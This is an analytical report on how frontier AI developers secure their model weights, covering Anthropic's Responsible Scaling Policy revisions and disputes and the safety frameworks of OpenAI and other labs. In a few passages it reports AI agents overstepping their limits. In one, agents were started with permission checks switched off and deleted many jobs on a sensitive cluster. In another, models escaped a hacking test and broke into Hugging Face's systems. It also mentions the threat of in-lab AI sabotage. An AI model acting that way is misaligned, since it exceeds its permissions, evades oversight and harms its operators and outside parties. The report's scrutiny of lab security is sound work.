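Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic helps outside organisations find flaws in their own software using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and health care.

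Anthropic's spending on Glasswing mainly benefits the security of its partners and their customers. The company contributes staff time and computing power, and it gave up sales by restricting the model. Anthropic probably gains a little too, since fixes to widely used software also protect the labs that run it. The programme could also slightly increase the risk to the lab, because more outsiders have access to a powerful model, although Leodex notes that each organisation must first meet Anthropic's security requirements. Glasswing is good evidence that Anthropic will commit some resources to reducing cyberattacks in general, but weak evidence about how well it guards its own weights.

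### Adverts and bug bounties

Job adverts are public and specific, but they don't show how many people a company hired. Anthropic's advert for a security programme manager, for example, ties the job to the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules. This shows that somebody at the company wanted the work done and probably had approval to hire, but not that anyone took the job. A company may also use one advert to fill several posts, replace somebody who left, or leave an advert up for months while it looks for the right person.

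Job adverts are more useful when a researcher saves them over time. If the same senior post stays open from January to October, the company is struggling to fill it or isn't trying very hard. If the advert disappears and someone with that title appears on a professional networking site, the company has probably filled the post. Counting such profiles gives a rough minimum for the team's size, although many security staff don't list their jobs online, and people who have left don't always update their profiles.

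Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who find and report security flaws. Companies advertise the maximum payment for a single flaw, which doesn't show how much they spend in total. If a developer offers up to $100,000 and pays the maximum ten times in a year, it spends $1 million, less than the average cost of one Anthropic employee. The maximum still matters because a flaw that would let a thief reach the weights could be worth far more than $100,000 to a foreign intelligence service, so an honest researcher who reports it accepts less than it could sell for.

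Total bounty payments are also hard to interpret. A low total may mean that the company has strong defences, or that few skilled people looked for flaws. The programme's rules are more informative, because they list the systems that outsiders may test. Many chatbot flaws are unrelated to the machines that store the weights, and a bounty for getting the model to break its rules is spending on preventing misuse. A bounty programme is most relevant to lab security when it covers internal systems and the company reports how quickly it fixes reported flaws.

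### Silence, and the other developers

When a company publishes no security budget, an analyst should record the amount as unknown. The budget could be small, or it could be large and kept private because the company doesn't want to help attackers or invite critics to demand a bigger one. Entering zero could therefore understate what the company has paid, and assuming a large secret programme could overstate it.

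Security is a better reason for withholding some facts than others. A list of controls might help an attacker choose a route to the weights. The total number of security staff would help much less, and last year's total less still. If a company describes its controls in detail but says its security headcount is too sensitive to share, it has either misjudged which is riskier to disclose or has another reason for withholding the number.

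Anthropic's figures don't help much in judging its rivals' security, because most of those rivals belong to larger companies that do many other things. Even a very large security total for the whole company can reveal very little about security at its AI lab.

| Developer | Accounts to read | What else a security total may cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own | ChatGPT accounts, customer data and compliance |
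| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's | Search, email, cloud services and security products for customers |
| Meta | Its own | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Microsoft | Its own | Windows, cloud services and security products for customers |
| xAI | SpaceX's | Rockets and satellites |

Security announcements from Google and Microsoft need particular care because both companies sell security products. Part of any investment they announce may go to developing those products, which is ordinary business rather than a sacrifice. An analyst should leave out any open-weight models when assessing Meta. Some of what cloud companies spend on security protects the weights of rivals' models as well as their own.

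Shares of staff are just as hard to compare. If 2 per cent of a company's 200,000 employees work on security, it has 4,000 security staff, but perhaps only 50 of them protect its frontier models. A specialised lab with 5 per cent of its 2,000 employees in security has 100 security staff, and could easily be putting more effort into protecting its models. The shares are comparable only if both companies count the same kind of work.

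A legislative aide or journalist could get comparable answers by putting the same questions to every developer:

- On a named date, how many full-time employees had protecting weights, research secrets or internal systems as their main job? How many did a year earlier?
- How many approved posts on those teams were vacant, and how long had each been open?
- How much did the company spend on outside testers, and on secure buildings and hardware beyond what an ordinary facility would have cost?
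- How much of the reported total went on compliance, customer accounts, action against distillation, or help for outside organisations?
- If the company borrowed staff from other teams, how many stayed?

The SEC is unlikely to settle questions about companies' security spending and staffing. Its 2023 rules require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risk and who oversees it, but not to give a budget or headcount. A congressional committee could ask for both figures in confidence, which would address most of a company's objections that disclosing them would help attackers.

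## Whether Anthropic kept its promised security standards

A promise is easier to check than a budget if it specifies a standard and when that standard applies. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and has revised the policy several times since. It publishes a changelog with the policy, so outsiders can compare what it promised about securing its model weights with what it later did.

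### What the policy required

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, until 2026, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put the measures in place before reaching the next level, it had to pause development and deployment.

Anthropic calls the sets of measures AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 is the baseline, and its security measures aim to stop most opportunistic thieves. By 2025, Anthropic required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

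Keeping this promise could have cost Anthropic far more than the wages of a security team, because if it missed a security standard, it would have to hold back its best model while rivals sold theirs. The promise also gave Anthropic's security staff unusual leverage, since the next model couldn't go out until they had finished their work. But a promise to pause costs a company nothing until it reaches the next level with its security work unfinished, so the useful evidence is how Anthropic behaved as each standard came due.

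Anthropic loosened the wording of its security standards early on. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with a description of what they should achieve. It also dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, because it thought those models weren't yet dangerous enough to need that protection.

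Anthropic said the change would let it adapt its safeguards more flexibly, and a fixed list of controls does go out of date. But the later standard, "highly protected against most attackers", is harder for an auditor to check than a specific control, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Whether a company meets the later standard is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic made that judgement itself.

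### What Anthropic switched on in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 needed the higher standard, but the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. It wanted practice with the controls before they became essential, and it reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Opus 4 was less dangerous than feared.

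The decision was less voluntary than "precautionary" suggests. In its announcement, Anthropic explains that its policy required the higher standard for any model it couldn't yet place safely below the threshold. Opus 4 was such a model. Anthropic's other options were to delay the release while it tested further, or to break its own rule. Activating the higher standard is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic kept a promise when a valuable product depended on it, but weaker evidence that it went beyond the promise.

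The security half of ASL-3 consisted of more than 100 new controls. Anthropic described four of them in some detail:

- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic capped the traffic leaving the systems that hold the weights, and called this first version preliminary. It expected to lower the limits over time, until copying a whole model unnoticed became very difficult.
- **Approval by two people.** An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at that moment. The permission then expires automatically.
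- **Approved software only.** Company devices refuse to run programs that aren't on a list, which blocks the less sophisticated kinds of malware.
- **Stricter changes to code.** Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers, and engineers have to sign their changes cryptographically so that nobody can slip one in under another name.

Anthropic says many of the controls follow practices that other security-conscious organisations already use, and it describes only the limits on outgoing data as more unusual. Those limits are therefore the best evidence of additional spending, since a bank or a large software company might well have bought most of the other controls for commercial reasons.

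It is hard to judge how much the security measures hindered research. Anthropic says the new code reviews, some of which Claude helps with, didn't significantly slow its engineers. That is good design, but it also means the company gave up little for this control. Approval by two people probably takes more time, depending on how often researchers need direct access and how many are exempt. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some exemptions existed at the start. Anthropic had also anticipated in the standard that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would work on security, and it reported 5.2 per cent.

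Anthropic has kept the controls in place. It never used its right to return Opus 4's successors to the baseline, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, put Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 as well. According to the same report, Claude Sonnet 4 was still under ASL-2, so Anthropic's statements that it operates at ASL-3 do not cover all of its models.

Outside checks are the weakest part of the record. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to develop plans for audits, including tests by expert attackers, but didn't require it to publish proof that it had passed an independent audit before activation. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested improvements. Anthropic had working ASL-3 controls in May 2025, but no published, verified result.

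### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

The version of the standard that took effect on 14 May 2025 specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop and which it may disregard.

| Kind of attacker | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, activists and terrorists | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | About ten groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack |
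| Companies | Corporate espionage teams | Only those among the ten groups above |
| States | Broad campaigns that don't single out Anthropic | Operations aimed specifically at Anthropic |
| Insiders | Employees who can't get access to systems that process the weights | Anyone who has that access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. The two are similar for most outside attackers but differ on insiders. SL3 is supposed to stop a rogue employee with good access, whom ASL-3 does not cover, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and fall short of SL3. Anthropic may still meet parts of SL3 in practice, since approval by two people is a typical SL3 control.

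ASL-3 excludes states because of the threat it was meant to address. If the danger is that a model could help a terrorist with an undergraduate degree build a weapon, a government gains little from stealing it, since it can already hire weapons scientists. This is a coherent reason for a limited standard, but it leaves out the risk that a government will steal the model to speed up its own AI programme, or steal it and then fail to guard it.

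### The change eight days before activation

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders.

Anthropic defines an insider's sophistication by access, so an engineer who can request an hour on a machine that processes the weights counts as sophisticated, even with no talent for theft. A "basic" insider has no such access and would first have to break in. After the change, ASL-3 therefore promised protection mainly against the employees least able to steal the weights.

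Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons threat involves large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. They are more likely to do that with a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that reliably defeats the safeguards, than by stealing the weights, so the few employees who could steal a model make little difference to the risk. For models that can do AI research, Anthropic said the main danger was sabotage by the AI inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

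Critics accused Anthropic of weakening its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it, and thought the change mattered more than Anthropic admitted. Criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. If the standard doesn't have to withstand an employee with access, it may not withstand a gang that controls that employee's laptop, yet Anthropic still promises that it will stop gangs. Requiring approval by two people partly addresses this, because a gang with one stolen account would still need the second person. It helps less if many staff can work on systems that hold the weights without asking for approval each time.

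The critics also had a good reply to Anthropic's reasons. Someone might steal the weights to make money, and the model could then spread to people who want weapons. Once a model can do the work of a junior AI researcher, a careless or hostile lab that stole it could make faster progress, even if the model never sabotaged anyone.

The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic was meeting its old standard when it changed it. Anthropic may have met the standard with temporary measures that were too disruptive to keep, or it may have decided, while preparing for the release, that the old wording required the wrong thing. Nothing public rules out the possibility that the company changed the standard because it couldn't meet it.

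Three internal records would go a long way towards settling this:

- the number of employees who could get access to systems that process the weights on 13 May 2025
- the last security assessment before that date
- the date on which Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4. If that was before 14 May, the older standard applied, and the company should be able to show that it either met it or took temporary precautions.

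Guarding the weights against the people who work with them can require a colleague to inspect every command an engineer runs, which could have been expensive. Anthropic paid for the 100 controls, but it narrowed its promise to exclude these insiders before anyone could see whether it would pay for protection against them too.

### Staff at the cloud companies

A second dispute began in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this arrangement broke the policy.

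He argues that Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams under ASL-3 but can't be protected against espionage by its own hosts. His reasoning is that copies of Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs. It would be extremely hard to stop someone with that much access from reading a computer's memory.

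Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He put the chance at about 6 per cent that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk over the following year. He also said that Anthropic's choice wasn't especially reckless, and that he mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the 14 May change dealt with the problem. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point and said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. On this view, people at a cloud company who have access to the weights are insiders with access, whom ASL-3 does not cover.

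Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insiders" that way. He had assumed the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people, but on Karnofsky's reading it seemed to cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He said he meant this kind of access and didn't know why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights".

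The difference in wording determines whether ASL-3 covers theft by, for example, a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no authority to touch the weights. Under the policy as written, that manager is a sophisticated insider, and ASL-3 promises nothing about theft by such people. Under Karnofsky's interpretation, the manager is an ordinary attacker whom Anthropic has promised to stop. Karnofsky guessed, though not confidently, that it would be quite difficult for such a person to get the weights out, while Habryka guessed that it wouldn't be.

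In 2025, Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats, audit logs, outside testing and an approval process for access. These should help against a single rogue technician, but less against an order from the partner's leadership, because the partner operates many of the controls itself. Chips that protect the weights from the building's owner would be better protection, but the SL5 Task Force doesn't consider current chips good enough.

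Habryka's charge is unproven, since Anthropic won't discuss specific partnerships and outsiders can't inspect the machines. But Anthropic's choice of hosts does reveal something about its priorities. It added a third large host rather than limit its best models to a few specially secured sites, which would have meant losing customers and computing power. Adding the host may well have been right for the business and even for its mission, but it gave the company more places to defend.

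Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this point. Version 3.0, which followed in February 2026, left the question unresolved. It removed the disputed wording by dropping the list of attackers and the definitions of insiders.

### What became of the promise about states

At ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, Anthropic was expected to start protecting its weights against states. In March 2025 the company clarified which AI abilities would require more than ASL-3. They included substantially helping a moderately resourced state's weapons programme and dramatically speeding up AI progress.

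The same revision dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. Two months later Anthropic released Opus 4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, first published in the newsletter Obsolete, accused Anthropic of releasing the model without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. Anthropic answered that it had named the abilities that would trigger ASL-4, tested Opus 4 for them and found that the model fell short of them. This is a fair answer on the tests, but Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 security controls, so nobody could check whether it was on course to meet them.

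Anthropic never had to meet the security standards it had promised. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
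| Help expert teams to make new weapons far worse than past ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Probably about SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | "Moonshot" security research, and central logs of all critical AI development | Probably about SL4, plus protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

Security against states now appears only in the right-hand column, which lists recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The top row has also become less demanding for other companies. Anthropic now asks them to protect against "opportunistic" thieves, which is roughly what ASL-2, its own old baseline, was supposed to do. It once required ASL-3 of itself at that point, and it promises to keep ASL-3 for its own models.

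Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses to improve its protections while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is only sometimes convincing when applied to theft. If several rivals have equally capable models and guard them badly, a foreign intelligence service can steal one of theirs, and Anthropic's restraint achieves little. But if Anthropic has the best model, Anthropic itself has created the danger of its theft, and weak security at other companies is no excuse.

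Anthropic recognises this in its new policy. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But "highly capable" means roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models will be scarce. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' overall protection if all those with such models can make a similarly strong case. The conditions on both promises are so demanding that the promises may never take effect.

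Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months. The company removed it openly, gave its reasons, and did so before any model had triggered ASL-4, so it didn't break the promise in the ordinary sense. But it withdrew the promise before having to give anything up to keep it, as it had done with its promise about insiders in May 2025. Anyone who relied on the original policy as a commitment to secure Anthropic's models against states, whatever rivals did, can no longer do so.

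### The security goals on the roadmap

Version 3.0 replaced future ASLs with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to grade itself on them publicly and to try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them.

The main security goal is a set of "moonshot" research projects into unconventional ways to protect a lab against the world's best-resourced attackers. Customers are unlikely to insist on this research, so it would probably count as additional spending. In April 2026 Anthropic marked the goal of launching the projects as complete in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), because it had chosen two and started work on them. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

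Starting two projects is a modest achievement that ranks fairly low on the ladder of evidence, about level with an approved budget. An analyst would still want to know how many people work on the projects and what they have produced. By 5 May the roadmap had September 2026 target dates for the next stage.

At about the same time, Anthropic became less hopeful about keeping weights on isolated networks, which have no outside connection. In 2025 it had described its limits on outgoing data as a step towards such networks, which are also part of RAND's SL5. In the May 2026 roadmap, Anthropic (2026) said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It still planned to finish the first phase of the work. Its scepticism suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect to have SL5 in time.

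The policy also commits Anthropic to an "eyes on everything" system, which would collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including dishonest employees and misbehaving models. It could provide some of the protection against insiders that ASL-3 leaves out.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use was far from complete in the summer of 2026. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident that the company disclosed in its risk report that month. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent a task on a highly sensitive computing cluster. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record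 to check. Its automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long review of the same document, calls the reported progress marginal on the moonshots, the logs and two related safety goals. He thinks the goals would be inadequate even if Anthropic met all of them.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records one goal that the company completed on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, but that goal was about testing safeguards against misuse, not lab security. The page also includes goals that Anthropic has "meaningfully modified", so an analyst checking what happened to the September security targets should compare their wording on the two dates as well as their status.

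### What Anthropic reported in August 2026

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition includes an appendix on the security of the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the appendix says Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

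Anthropic's statement about its own security is fairly strong evidence, because the company had little to gain from making it. Ten weeks later it filed to sell shares to the public, and investors don't like to hear that a foreign government could steal the product. Its statement about other developers deserves less trust, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences and looks better if none of them has done more.

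The appendix lists ten controls. All of them have at least a rough counterpart in the report that Anthropic published when it activated ASL-3.

| Control in August 2026 | How it helps | Counterpart in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the copying of large files | Yes, in preliminary form |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | One dishonest or hacked employee isn't enough | Yes |
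| Approved software only | Blocks unknown programs | Yes |
| Hardware security keys | A stolen password isn't enough | Yes |
| Device authorisation | Unknown devices can't connect | Yes |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Keep copies in known places | Yes |
| Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | A hijacked session soon expires | Time limits on sessions |
| Network segmentation | An intruder can't move around freely | Yes |
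| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Staff can spot an attack sooner | Yes |
| Refusal of powerful commands from unapproved places | A thief can't use stolen logins from just anywhere | Access rules that depend on context |

The overlap shows that the controls have lasted. It also suggests that Anthropic has mostly improved its existing defences rather than moved up to a higher level. Such changes can still improve security a lot. For example, a limit on outgoing data can be nearly useless or very effective depending on how low it is set, and Anthropic may have lowered its limit considerably.

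The access and network changes Anthropic made while hardening its security in spring 2026 are some evidence of improvement. They also imply that its May 2025 controls had left sizeable gaps for nearly a year. According to the commentary, contractors got into an unreleased model in April 2026 with a key obtained through a flaw, but they didn't reach the weights.

Anthropic expects security to get harder for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several suppliers whose security varies, which supports part of Habryka's worry. Models are improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic makes it harder to distil its models or misuse them through an account, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

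The gap matters more because Anthropic now has a stronger model than any it sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plans to release it. Keeping the model in-house gives up revenue and presumably reduces the number of machines that hold a copy. Giving up that revenue would count as paying for security if security were the reason, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic may have built the model for internal work, or may not want to speed up its rivals. He also says that theft of the model would be extremely bad, and objects that Anthropic still guards it only to the ASL-3 standard.

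Under its policy, Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry depending partly on whether a model can greatly speed up AI research. In August, the company judged that its models couldn't yet do this, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Its models could therefore pass the threshold for SL4 without Anthropic noticing promptly, and building SL4 security takes far longer than improving a model.

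Outsiders also can't tell how well the ten controls work. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but redacted the caveats from the public version and didn't say which controls they concern. There are good reasons to hide such details from attackers. The policy gives regular staff the full report, but it requires an outside review only if the report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but hadn't. A congressional committee could ask Anthropic to disclose, in confidence, the six caveats, the current limit on outgoing data, and the number of people at Anthropic and its hosts who can reach a machine that holds the weights.

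## Whether other developers' security promises took effect

Anthropic is easy to criticise partly because it published fairly precise standards and a log of its changes to them. Its main rivals also publish safety frameworks, in some cases to comply with the law. The same four questions apply to them: what did the company promise about security, which AI ability triggers the promise, has a model reached that point, and what did the company then do? OpenAI has said something about all four. It is much easier to find out what Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon promised than what happened as a result.

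### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Ability | High | Critical |
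|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training to create known threats | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
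| AI research | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or keeps progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months |

OpenAI must meet its High security standard while it is still developing a model rated High in any category. Most protections against misuse can wait until release. This order makes sense because a thief can steal a model before its release.

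OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The AI Lab Watch newsletter piece *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company hadn't yet worked out what those would be.

OpenAI's High standard is a list of good practices, including strict limits on access, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits, whose findings OpenAI promises to summarise publicly. But OpenAI doesn't say which attackers the standard should stop. AI Lab Watch thinks the list sounds like SL2 or slightly better, and that it would be hard to tell whether a company had met it. Some of the wording supports this view, such as the line that access to models "may require additional approvals", which OpenAI could satisfy without ever requiring one.

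### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI released its first model treated as High for hacking in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six months later it had to apply the stricter promise. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model called Astra was Critical. It said it was restricting network access, adding monitoring, and strengthening the protection and encryption of the weights. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It concluded that Astra was Critical on 1 September and released the model two days later.

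It isn't clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt work until it had specified a Critical security standard. It stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. That fits the promise's wording if the standard already existed, but OpenAI described the controls in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether or when it wrote the standard.

OpenAI had time to update its framework before a model reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and in 2025 it said it expected to do so. AI Lab Watch thought the threshold sounded very high, but Astra reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the first Astra announcement, still only promised a revision.

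OpenAI accepted delays and higher computing costs to strengthen its controls that summer. It paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It says that the work on its research systems brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing it covers. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release of its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so the government doesn't seem to have forced the decision.

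Only some of this is evidence that the framework took effect. The two-week pause followed an embarrassing incident in which other OpenAI models escaped a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI would have had strong reasons to respond to that even without a framework. The finding about Astra came later and can't have delayed the release by more than 27 days, the time between the first announcement and the launch.

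Even less of it counts as protection of the weights. OpenAI said its safeguards for Astra had to address two dangers, malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself, and didn't include theft. Some of the measures still make theft harder, since it is harder to copy files from an isolated network. But monitoring a model's reasoning won't detect an employee copying a file. The encryption and access controls are the clearest additions to lab security, and OpenAI hasn't given a separate cost for them.

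### What OpenAI discloses about its security

Developers publish a safety report called a system card with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two short paragraphs on security controls. They mention limits on outgoing data, tools for detecting attempts to copy the weights, a programme to manage insider risk, and stronger network isolation. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The two paragraphs on security controls don't name a class of attacker, a security level or an auditor. They also don't summarise any audit findings, although the High standard includes a promise of public summaries.

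OpenAI discloses far more about misuse. In the same card, it reports that four outside organisations tried to defeat Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. It also estimates that one part of its automated testing used 200,000 chip-hours. OpenAI later added two cheaper models to the card, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treats as High. It refers readers to the previous generation's card for their safeguards.

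OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, is a little more specific. In it, OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, uses multi-party approval, screens staff, and restricts outgoing traffic by default where models run. If it was already encrypting unreleased weights in May, the encryption it announced in August must have been stronger or covered copies that the earlier protection missed, but OpenAI hasn't said which.

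The same document lists two common outside checks. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountancy firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification covers how the company manages information security. Many ordinary software companies have both, and neither shows that a lab can stop a particular class of attacker. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to test its defences. These tests could produce better evidence, although OpenAI chose the tester and would presumably decide what to publish.

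### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. METR lists five subjects that version 3.0 covers: weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions).

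Google DeepMind recommends a security level for several of these points, ranging from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4 in the version that AI Lab Watch reviewed. It recommends SL4 for models that do AI research with almost no human involvement, and SL3 for slightly less capable models.

These levels are easier to interpret than OpenAI's High standard because RAND describes the attackers each one should stop. It is clear from those descriptions that even the top recommendation isn't meant to stop a state's highest-priority operations.

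Google DeepMind hasn't promised to follow its own security recommendations, which it presents as advice for the whole industry. It says its adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argues that one company's security does little for society if others leave similar models unprotected. This is a good argument about the threat from terrorists, who need only one copy of a dangerous model and don't care whose it is. Like Anthropic's version, it is much weaker if the company has the best model.

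OpenAI has a similar escape clause, with more conditions. It may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition could be very easy to meet, since almost any security is more protective than that of a rival that publishes its weights.

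### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

All four of these companies' frameworks included some protection for weights when METR compared them in December 2025. They differ in what triggers extra precautions:

- **Meta** asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe involving hacking or chemical or biological weapons. A dangerous model might therefore not qualify if people could get the same help elsewhere. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk.
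- **xAI** relies heavily on numerical test scores, which are easy to check. But it describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".
- **Microsoft** rates models from low to critical on weapons, hacking and autonomy. It uses qualitative judgement, which it says gives it flexibility.
- **Amazon** promises "appropriate safeguards" when tests demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, an inconclusive test triggers nothing. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has treated models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

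METR found that Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks include conditions for halting development, while xAI's and Amazon's include conditions only for halting release. Holding back a release does not by itself protect the model's weights, because a thief can still take them from the company's own machines.

### How the promises compare

A company marked "Not established" in the table may still have acted. Changing that entry would require both a dated statement that a named model had reached the threshold and a description of the security controls in place at that time. The frameworks may also have changed since METR and AI Lab Watch reviewed them.

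| Developer | Promise | Trigger | Activation | Detail disclosed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | A list of security practices, with no attackers named | High ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research | Yes, for hacking by February 2026 | Types of control | General SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Halt development until it specifies a standard | Critical ability in any of the same areas | Partial pause from 7 August 2026 | Encryption, access controls and isolation, in general terms | No auditor named in the Astra card's security passage |
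| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4 | Critical Capability Levels | Not established | Levels but no details of the plan, according to AI Lab Watch | No accountability mechanism, according to AI Lab Watch |
| Meta | Protection for weights; stop development if it can't mitigate a critical risk | A model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | Not established | Not established | Not established |
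| xAI | Protection for weights | Test scores for malicious use and loss of control | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft | Protection for weights, and conditions for halting development | Risk ratings for weapons, hacking and autonomy | Not established | Not established | Not established |
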